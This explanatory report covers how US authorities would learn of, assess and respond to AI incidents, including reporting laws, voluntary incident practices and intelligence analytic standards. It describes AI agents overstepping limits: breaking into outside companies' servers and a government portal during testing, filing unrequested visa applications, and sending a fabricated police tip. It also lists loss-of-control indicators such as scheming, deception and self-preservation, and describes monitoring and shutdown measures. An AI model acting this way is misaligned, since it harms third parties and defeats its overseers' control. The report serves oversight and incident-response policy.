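# How governments would assess an AI threat, raise the alert and authorise emergency action

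## The decision chain and its terms

When an AI system becomes dangerous, a government has to learn of it, judge how serious it is, prepare, bring the responsible officials together and decide what to order. An AI threat is current or expected serious harm from an AI system that is used by an adversary, acts outside its operator's control or fails in military use. US officials wrote down parts of the procedure for such threats in the autumn of 2026 and are still designing the rest.

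Suppose the night staff at an AI company discover that agents they are testing (AI systems that act by themselves, for instance by running programs or using websites) have broken into another firm's servers and are still active there. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes a similar incident from the summer of 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. The staff can cut off their own agents without asking anyone, but they cannot order the other firm to disconnect its servers, and they may not know whether the agents have left copies of themselves elsewhere. The people they must tell, the people who then judge the danger and the people who have the authority to order further action are usually different.

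### Five steps from warning to order

1. Report. Whoever sees the first sign passes it to someone who can do something about it. The report covers what happened, when, and to which systems, and it may turn out to be wrong.
2. Assess. Analysts work out whether the event is real, who or what caused it, how far it could spread and how good their evidence is. They do not choose the response.
3. Set the alert level. An official moves people and equipment to a higher or lower state of readiness. Each level has its own list of actions, which planners settled in advance: recalling staff, say, or watching certain networks more closely.
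4. Convene. The officials who hold the relevant powers meet and compare options. In the United States, the gravest matters go from there to the President with a recommendation.
5. Authorise. Someone with the legal power to do so orders a particular measure, which could be anything from halting one training run to using military force.

Real events will not follow this order. A company would normally stop its own agents before it wrote to anyone, and officials may well meet while the analysts are still arguing.

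Raising the alert level lets people act sooner but does not authorise them to act, and the two are easily confused. Even at a high level of DEFCON, the US military's five-step readiness scale, forces need a separate order before they use a weapon. No government is known to use a comparable scale for AI, but the same rule would have to apply to one. During a raised alert, a military cyber team might be ready to run an operation against a foreign server, but it would still need separate authorisation to do so.

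There is a practical reason to keep the alert level separate from permission to act. Officials can raise readiness on thin evidence because they can lower it again, though higher readiness costs money and tires staff, whereas they cannot undo a strike on a data centre. If a higher alert level also gave permission to act, officials would either wait for better evidence, which defeats the purpose of an early alert, or raise the level on a false alarm and trigger the action.

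An order that has to pass from a night shift up to the President could easily come too late. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. One remedy is to authorise a narrow measure in advance, to take effect when a defined trigger occurs. Developers can already do this on their own machines. According to the National Law Review's summary, the ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 include automatically shutting down the affected agent runs and pausing similar agents. This advance authorisation covers only the company's own systems. An automatic measure against someone else's computers would need legal power over them, which is much harder to grant in advance.

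### The US bodies

Seven American institutions come up repeatedly.

- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies and is the President's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton, who holds the post, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, as MeriTalk reports in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).
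- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its Super Intelligence Security Center handles AI.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and similar services defend their computers.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is NIST's testing centre. Under its earlier name, CAISI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.
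- The National Security Council is the forum in which the President takes up security questions with cabinet members and advisers. It coordinates and advises, and it commands no forces.
- The Defense Department runs the armed forces. The executive branch styles it the Department of War, as in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), so the same official may appear as an Under Secretary of Defense in one account and an Under Secretary of War in another.
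- Cyber Command is the military command that defends the armed forces' networks and, on orders, carries out operations in foreign ones.

Roughly, the NSA and CAISSI gather information, Cyber Command acts, and the President considers the findings and options together at the National Security Council.

### From "AI" to "SI"

Some of these offices have "Super Intelligence" in their names because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allows. The full text of the executive order appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

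The order uses "superintelligence" (SI) to mean exactly the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition covers fairly ordinary prediction software as well as frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. AI researchers usually reserve the word for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but an official who writes of an "SI control incident" is not claiming that the system outthinks humans.

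Trump's stated reason, which he gave to the UN General Assembly a week earlier, was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. News accounts add another motive, the technology's unpopularity. The Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI.

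The order changes little outside government offices. It creates no duties for private companies and has no penalties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Statutes keep the old term, as do documents that predate the order, so official papers from June 2026 use "AI" and those from October use "SI", with the same meaning. But Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower one, the reach of every law that relies on the present wording could change. Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, will make the new term mandatory, though neither the White House nor the Commission immediately gave details, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*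 (2026).

### Three kinds of AI threat

AI agents might be inside someone else's servers because an enemy sent them, their developer has lost control of them, or a military system has gone wrong. The damage may look the same in each case, but different officials should take the lead, mainly because a different party has the means to stop the system.

If an adversary is using the AI, the adversary controls whether it is shut down. Officials need to know who is behind the attack and have ways to block, punish or deter them. This work would fall to the intelligence agencies, CISA (which would help the victims), prosecutors and possibly Cyber Command. In October 2026 the Justice Department set up its own task force against misuse of AI by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations and fraudsters. It includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, as the law firm Bracewell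 describes in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer constrain, correct or shut down an AI system. No foreign government is directing it, so there is nobody to threaten or bargain with. The company that built the system knows it best and probably noticed the trouble first. Officials turned to the developer in a recent case that Clayton described, after Anthropic reported that its agents had sent applications to a live government website during testing. They told the company to help those affected, patch its systems and prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said. That approach works while the developer can still intervene. If copies of a model were running on hardware that its developer could not reach, the company would still be responsible but unable to act, and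 the matter would pass to whoever controlled the hardware.

A failure in military use might be a targeting system that picks the wrong vehicle, or a warning system that reports an attack nobody has launched. The government operates these systems itself, so commanders can withdraw them, and responsibility runs up the chain of command to the Secretary and the President. They may have to deal with a foreign government at the same time, since the affected state could mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. Much of the evidence will be secret, so a civilian body such as CAISSI will have a smaller role.

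NIST sorts events differently. It is considering a two-part revision of its standard guidance on responding to computer incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This division makes sense for a company's response team, which has to know whether to repair a defence or correct a model's behaviour. It is less helpful to someone deciding which officials in Washington to alert, because the second part would group together a criminal's use of a model and a model's own misbehaviour.

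### Control incidents and near-misses

Since October 2026, the United States has had official definitions of the milder events that may precede a loss of control, set out in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). An SI control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to define the task or keep humans in oversight. Those rules may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect any outsider. An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An agent that tried to reach the open internet but was stopped by a barrier would probably count as a near-miss.

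The agencies compare this definition with the older one of a cybersecurity incident, which in US law covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems, as well as breaches of security and acceptable-use rules. A control incident differs in that the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But an agent could also make a payment or move machinery without authorisation, which might be a control incident even though no computer system was breached.

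Anthropic's case is borderline. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Since nobody had told it to leave the practice site, this looks like a control incident. The department said that its systems were never compromised, so it was hardly a break-in, though the filings arguably violated the site's rules of use.

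The agencies do not define "significant". They ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common score, one developer may classify an event as an incident while another classifies a similar event as a near-miss, and counts from different companies will not be comparable.

"Uninstructed" has a stricter meaning. The action must not come from the instructions of the operator or any adversarial source. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page (a prompt injection), or if someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave on a signal, the agencies regard the resulting actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They regard the actions of a hostile state's AI agents the same way when those agents follow the state's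 instructions. The new definition therefore leaves out most of what an adversary might do with AI. It probably leaves out many military failures too, since hitting the wrong target while carrying out an assigned task is an error but may not overstep any limit.

The night staff cannot apply this test immediately. They can see that their agents are inside another firm's servers, but finding out whether a hidden instruction sent them there may take days of reading logs. The reporting arrangements partly allow for this delay. According to the National Law Review, a developer should first make whatever reports the law requires, including those on cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement, and should then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's centre what the agents did without permission and why. The compulsory reports therefore mostly cover the system that was broken into, and the government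 relies largely on the developer's voluntary account to learn about the AI that broke in.

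## Getting the first report to the government

US agencies cannot normally see inside a developer's test systems, so they learn of most AI incidents because someone decides to tell them. This may be the developer, the victim, an outside evaluator or a worried employee. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for the agency's May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from the continual exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. An incident report is a formal notification to a designated authority about an event that meets some threshold.

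Outsiders may learn of an incident before the developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. A developer therefore needs a way for outsiders to reach it, as well as a government contact in Washington.

The agency receiving a report also has to notice it. A researcher at the security firm GitGuardian found CISA's cloud keys in a public code repository in the spring of 2026 and got no answer to nine emails, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). CISA learned of the leak on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it. The agency later conceded that its reporting channels "were not well defined" and that it had to write a response plan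 for this kind of leak during the incident. The leak did not involve AI, but a developer whose AI agents had broken into another firm would send its cybersecurity report to the same agency.

### The ten key practices

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are the closest thing to a federal procedure for reporting an AI incident to the government. The agencies do not offer them as legal or compliance guidance. The practices are meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

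Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access their task needs, limit agents' network connections to an approved list and assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" security weaknesses. They also recommend drills, outside auditors and a channel for affected third parties to report incidents. They say senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before a training run or evaluation starts.

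Each developer also scores the incident's severity at this stage, using its own criteria. The agencies suggest considering the actions that the agents took without instruction and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. They add that some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. The score may well determine whether a report goes outside the company, because a company could reasonably send a low-scoring event to its engineers and a high-scoring one to its chief executive and the government. Setting the criteria in advance lets staff choose them before anyone has a reason to prefer a low score.

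Under practices 3 and 4, developers define what each agent may do and watch for departures from those limits. The National Law Review lists the places to watch: the model, the software around it (the harness), the machine it runs on and the network. Developers can also plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent is somewhere it should not be. The monitoring software also needs protection, because an agent's output could contain an attack on it.

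Once something has gone wrong, practices 5 and 6 call for developers to preserve evidence and stop the agents. Developers should keep the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), its intermediate versions, the test environment and the logs, including records of actions that the system blocked. The logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant, and should allow investigators to reconstruct each agent's actions and recorded reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a model closely related to the one under investigation might share its faults. Meanwhile, the developer should stop the agents, automatically where it can, and revoke any credentials they obtained. Stopping the agents can conflict with preserving evidence. For example, if staff rebuilt a compromised machine before copying its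 contents, they could destroy evidence that an outside assessor would later ask for.

Practice 7 sets conditions for restarting. The developer rebuilds from versions it has verified, repairs or reports the weaknesses that the agents exploited, and confirms that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It should then check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' actions against them. Someone has to document the decision to resume and the remaining risk. Incidents during training carry a further condition, because a careless repair could reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. The company can decide to restart without an official's approval.

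Reporting is listed last, as practices 8 to 10, but is meant to happen throughout. Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those whose systems were only used to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security teams. Practice 9 covers reports to the government, both the compulsory ones and the voluntary account to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. The public should receive details, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

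Victims get much less help. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that none of the organisations hit in 2026 was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He sells security services and has an interest in highlighting this gap, but it is real. Two weeks after NIST published the practices, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

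### What the law compels

Reporting duties with deadlines come from US states and the European Union. California's SB 53 was the first such American law, and Ziosi (2026) credits it in *Trust but Verify* with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act sets one duty for "high-risk" systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as medical devices or hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

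| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to defeat safety controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable public-safety authority | 1 January 2026 |
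| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident, defined on similar lines | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | With the other high-risk duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
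| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million fails to report, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Every three months, these larger companies must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, so the state should receive information even when there has been no incident.

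The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines. Most require injury or major damage, and an agent that moves through another company's servers may cause neither. California's clause on deception is the main exception. State officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, says Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. That bill set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and its triggers included some autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it raised the risk of critical harm, so it might have covered the attack.

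*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much wider trigger. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case" setting out claims about why the system is safe to deploy. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. For example, if the developer had claimed it could contain an agent, the agent's escape from its test environment would count even if no one was harmed. But several of the 2026 incidents happened in testing, when the developer might not yet have written a case.

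Congress is considering a narrower rule. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its August technical report.

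Three of those days passed before the victim announced the incident, and the other four before the developer recognised that its own agents were responsible. A legal deadline would not have shortened either delay, because deadlines run from when a developer discovers or determines that an incident has happened. If the event had met California's threshold, the state's 15-day deadline would have run from 20 July to 4 August. A 24-hour rule would have required a report by 21 July. Better monitoring would have helped earlier, as would a faster exchange of logs between Hugging Face and the companies whose agents might have been involved. Until 20 July, anyone reading the victim's announcement could reasonably have suspected criminals or a foreign state.

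The Australian case was slower. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Depending on the day in August when OpenAI found out, the access went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, and OpenAI then took 10 to 40 days to tell Canberra. At least half the delay therefore came before discovery, and no notification deadline could have shortened that part. Under a 72-hour rule, Canberra would have known 7 to 37 days sooner. A 15-day rule might have saved up to 25 days, or none if OpenAI learned of the access at the very end of August, since it would then have told Canberra within the deadline anyway.

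California's law sends the report to an office in Sacramento, and under the voluntary practices it would go to CAISSI and the NSA. Neither guarantees that a foreign government learns of an intrusion into its own systems. Whether it does depends on practice 8, the advice to notify affected parties, or on officials passing the report along.

Anthropic's disclosures show a similar pattern. In late July 2026 the company announced that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. The incidents dated back as far as April, according to Anadolu Agency's report of the announcement. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. In a separate incident, one of the company's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody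 detected it for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

Such delays can also destroy evidence. The Mitiga executive writes that companies typically keep their access logs for 90 days. Under that policy, OpenAI's notice to Australia would have arrived about six days before the relevant logs were deleted, and Google's confirmation would have arrived after they were gone. This is a reason for developers to tell a victim as soon as they reasonably suspect an incident, even if they cannot yet explain what their agents did.

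### What has changed since 2024

Reports of an AI threat might not reach government officials. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escaping control, a foreign theft of model weights, and users defeating a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, several employees of the leading AI company believe that the new system threatens national security. They could alert the government, but they do not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously.

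California has since given such employees some protection. SB 53 requires developers to set up internal channels for raising concerns, forbids retaliation against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets them sue if they face it. Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on other laws.

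Wasil and colleagues also recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. Developers now have two named bodies to report to, CAISSI and the NSA's centre, and CISA has a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI-related cybersecurity information. These arrangements settle who should receive a report, but not whether someone qualified would be there to take it at night.

The government also has more regular contact with developers than it did. Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to interview employees at frontier companies routinely and to place resident inspectors inside them, as nuclear regulators do. Instead, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the government's testing centre early access to their models. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that the centre lacked the staff and computing power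 of the large companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). A presidential order the following month provided for access 30 days before release, also voluntary, and ruled out its use to make pre-clearance compulsory, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Testing a model before release may reveal a dangerous ability, but officials will not learn from it what the developer's agents have done recently.

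Government and industry have begun to practise sharing information during an AI incident, in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. Yet in November 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was still calling for regular exercises and a mechanism to review incidents afterwards. The division of labour among agencies, another of the 2024 concerns, is clearer for receiving reports than for what happens next.

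### Would compulsion make companies less candid?

Opponents of compulsory reporting argue that it would leave the government knowing less. If discovering an incident starts a legal deadline, a company has a reason not to look too hard for one. Staff may write less down, lawyers may take over the investigation, and borderline events may be recorded as near-misses. Opponents think a voluntary report to engineers at CAISSI will contain more of what officials need than a cautious filing that meets the legal minimum.

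There is some evidence for the part about lawyers. The law firm's summary in the National Law Review advises companies to conduct incident investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. But this advice is about the voluntary practices, which the summary predicts courts and others will use as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. Keeping government reports voluntary does not remove the fear of lawsuits from victims that companies already have.

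How the law treats a report also matters. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to report an incident or for making false statements about its compliance, but not for the incident itself. The Act also exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. US aviation has long combined mandatory reporting with confidential reporting. Operators must notify federal investigators of accidents immediately, while pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system and usually escape a penalty if the violation was inadvertent.

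Something similar would suit AI. When agents have reached an outside party, the victim may find out anyway, so a company gains little by staying silent and the government can plausibly enforce a short deadline for reporting the bare facts. But often only the developer knows about a near-miss, so a compulsory rule would be hard to police, and offering confidentiality would probably bring in more information than threatening a fine. The record so far does not show that voluntary reporting is enough for incidents with victims. Anthropic did come forward about the three organisations, but OpenAI held the Medicare information for at least ten days. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents disclosed by four developers between July and October and believes the true number is above 80, though nobody has verified his estimate.

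The incentive not to look is still the hardest part of the objection to answer, because a shorter deadline strengthens it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself proposed a remedy in August 2026. It asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Under that duty, a company that failed for weeks to notice its agents inside someone else's network would have to explain its monitoring, even if it reported the intrusion on the day it found out.

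## Judging whether the threat is real

The first report of an AI incident is usually a hurried account by a developer or a victim, and analysts have to test it before officials rely on it. US intelligence agencies do this under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive binds the NSA but not the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so the two agencies may express their doubts about the same report in different ways.

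### How analysts reach a judgement

In the case of the night staff whose agents are inside another firm's servers, analysts would start by collecting the developer's logs, the victim's logs and whatever the NSA or internet companies had seen of the traffic between the two firms. Under the directive, they must describe the quality of each source, including how complete and how old it is, whether it may be biased and how likely it is that someone is deceiving them. They must also say what information is missing.

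Analysts then set out rival explanations. The agents may have gone beyond their task without any instruction. An outsider may have stolen the developer's passwords and be working from its machines, or may have hidden an instruction in a web page that the agents read. A colleague may have approved the test and forgotten to tell the night shift. A log entry showing that the agents entered the server fits all of these explanations, so it does little to help analysts choose between them. A login to the developer's machines from an unknown address, an hour before the intrusion, would make stolen passwords a more likely explanation. Under the directive, this comparison is particularly important when the uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have grave results, and analysts must name the evidence that would change their minds.

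The analysts state their judgement, how probable it is and, separately, how confident they are in its basis. They list any assumptions the judgement depends on. If another agency disagrees on something significant, they must tell the reader. Dissent can be worth reading. In the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the State Department's intelligence bureau refused to endorse the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and it turned out to be right.

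The directive also requires analysis to arrive in time to be useful. In a fast-moving AI incident, analysts would probably have to give a first assessment within hours, based on poor evidence, and correct it several times afterwards.

### Probability and confidence

Analysts adopted a fixed vocabulary because ordinary words had misled their readers. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls a 1951 estimate in which American analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, had in mind about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the same wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

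The directive now gives analysts two sets of terms, each tied to the same seven bands.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

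The scale has no term for anything below 1%, so an analyst who wants to distinguish a danger of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000 has to use numbers.

Confidence describes the basis of the judgement, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Two analysts might both give a "roughly even chance" that an agent has copied itself to an outside server, though one has full but conflicting logs from both companies and the other has only a single phone call from the developer. An official deciding whether to wait needs to know that the second analyst's estimate could change a lot by morning.

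Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to merge them. An assessment of the night staff's report might therefore read: "The agents probably acted without outside instruction. Confidence in this judgement is low because the developer supplied all the logs."

In a paper written in 2019 and released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, complained that the directive had never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies use "high", "moderate" and "low" but apply different criteria, and analysts appear to choose "moderate" by default. Likelihood and confidence are also not fully independent, because near-certainty requires good evidence. The researchers give the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then expresses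 low confidence, which they call nonsensical.

Analysts may not use the scale much in a crisis, either. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, estimates that analysts use the directive's terms less than 30% of the time and argues that the best intelligence often reaches officials by email or phone. Officials would probably get a phone call on the night of an AI incident, and the caller could go back to using a phrase like "serious possibility".

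### What one alarm is worth

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose analysts receive alerts from a detector meant to find AI agents that have escaped their developer's control. Before any alert, the chance that a given agent has escaped is 1 in 1,000. The detector catches 90% of escapes and gives a false alarm for 1% of agents that have not escaped.

In 100,000 checks, about 100 would involve a real escape, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms would be genuine, so the probability of an escape after a single alarm is about 8%. In the directive's vocabulary, that is still "very unlikely", even though the detector is right about 99% of the time. False alarms outnumber real ones because harmless cases are so much more common.

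Now suppose that a second detector of the same quality, using different evidence, checks the 1,089 cases. It flags 81 of the 90 real escapes and only about 10 of the 999 harmless cases. The probability that a case flagged by both detectors is a real escape rises to 81 in 91, or about 89%, which is "very likely".

This jump depends on the second alarm being independent, meaning that a mistake by one detector does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Two teams reading the same developer's logs are not independent. If a wrong timestamp or a mislabelled machine misled the first team, it will probably mislead the second as well. If the second team confirmed every real escape but also repeated four out of five false alarms, 90 of the roughly 889 cases reported by both teams would be genuine, and the probability would have risen only from 8% to 10%. Officials would have two reports and would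 still have to call an escape very unlikely. Logs from the victim's servers would be better evidence than another reading of the developer's.

Officials in Washington can find it hard to see when several reports repeat the same source. Dhami (2018) points out that agencies working together rely on earlier intelligence reporting, so a misunderstanding about uncertainty in one report can compound in later ones. If CAISI passes a developer's account to the NSA and both mention it to the White House, an official could easily count one source as two or three. Nuclear warning officers face a similar problem with false alarms, so they look for confirmation from a second type of sensor.

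The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If 1 system in 100 had escaped, rather than 1 in 1,000, the first alarm would raise the probability to about 48%, a "roughly even chance". Nobody has a well-founded starting figure for loss of control. The intrusions of 2026 are good evidence that agents sometimes enter systems they were not told to enter, so analysts should raise their starting estimate for such intrusions. But the intrusions are much weaker evidence of how often people become unable to stop an agent.

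### Indications and warning

Analysts can prepare for some threats by listing the signs in advance, a method known as indications and warning. During the Cold War, for example, analysts watched for an army recalling reservists, moving fuel and dispersing its aircraft, because it would probably have had to do all three before attacking. Writing the list before a crisis makes it harder for analysts to explain away every sign as it appears, and helps intelligence collectors know what to look for.

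The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method to AI. The Institute, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators:

- Scheming: the system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable users or its operators, or coordinates with other AI systems to get around human control.
- Deception: it systematically creates false beliefs, whether by misstatement or by leaving things out.
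- Self-preserving behaviour: it acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it obtains permissions, data, services or human help beyond what its operator allowed.
- Goal misgeneralisation: it competently pursues a goal that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation.
- Model and behaviour drift: it gradually loses its safe behaviour over successive deployments.

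The Institute distinguishes between an indicator, which is a possible sign, and an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. For example, the possibility that an AI might copy itself to avoid deletion is an indicator, while a log of a model doing so would be an indication. The analyst should also record whether the log came from a laboratory test or from a system in ordinary use. The Institute's warning levels depend partly on this difference.

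According to the Institute, each of the seven behaviours has already occurred in experiments, academic research or deployed products. Yet it also calls loss of control hypothetical and accepts that there is no hard evidence yet of the potential for it. These claims are compatible, since a sign can appear without the event, but they limit how useful the list is for warning. A sign is useful for warning only if it appears much more often before real trouble than at other times. The invented detector meets that test because it raises alarms in 90% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones, but nobody has comparable figures for deception or drift. If most advanced models deceive someone occasionally, analysts will learn little from another instance and would do better to watch for a change in its frequency or seriousness.

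Some of the indicators also overlap. A model that schemes will probably deceive, so a single incident could match two or three entries on the list without providing independent evidence for each. Unauthorised resource acquisition is perhaps the most useful entry, because analysts can see it directly in network logs, whereas they can only infer scheming by judging what the model was trying to do.

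An analyst who reports that loss of control is "likely" has to state which definition applies, because definitions differ. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would count as loss of control any case in which an AI system operated beyond its intended scope or deviated from established rules. The Institute uses the term only when a system's operators can no longer prevent, constrain or undo the results. The Hugging Face attack would probably meet the bill's definition, but it is doubtful that it would meet the Institute's.

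Three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology argue in its *Q&A* (2026) that people would probably lose control of AI gradually. One of them, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says that companies often dismiss odd behaviour in deployed systems as "glitches". If she is right, the evidence for a slow loss of control would be scattered across minor reports from many companies, and analysts would find it only by comparing those reports.

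### Why AI evidence is difficult

The developer holds most of the evidence and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It might play down an incident or overstate how capable its model is. Investigators of a conventional intrusion also depend on the victim's records, but they can often study the attacker's tools. When the incident involves a frontier model, investigators may need the developer's permission and computers to reproduce it. Analysts should treat the developer's account as one source with a known interest, and look for logs that someone else kept.

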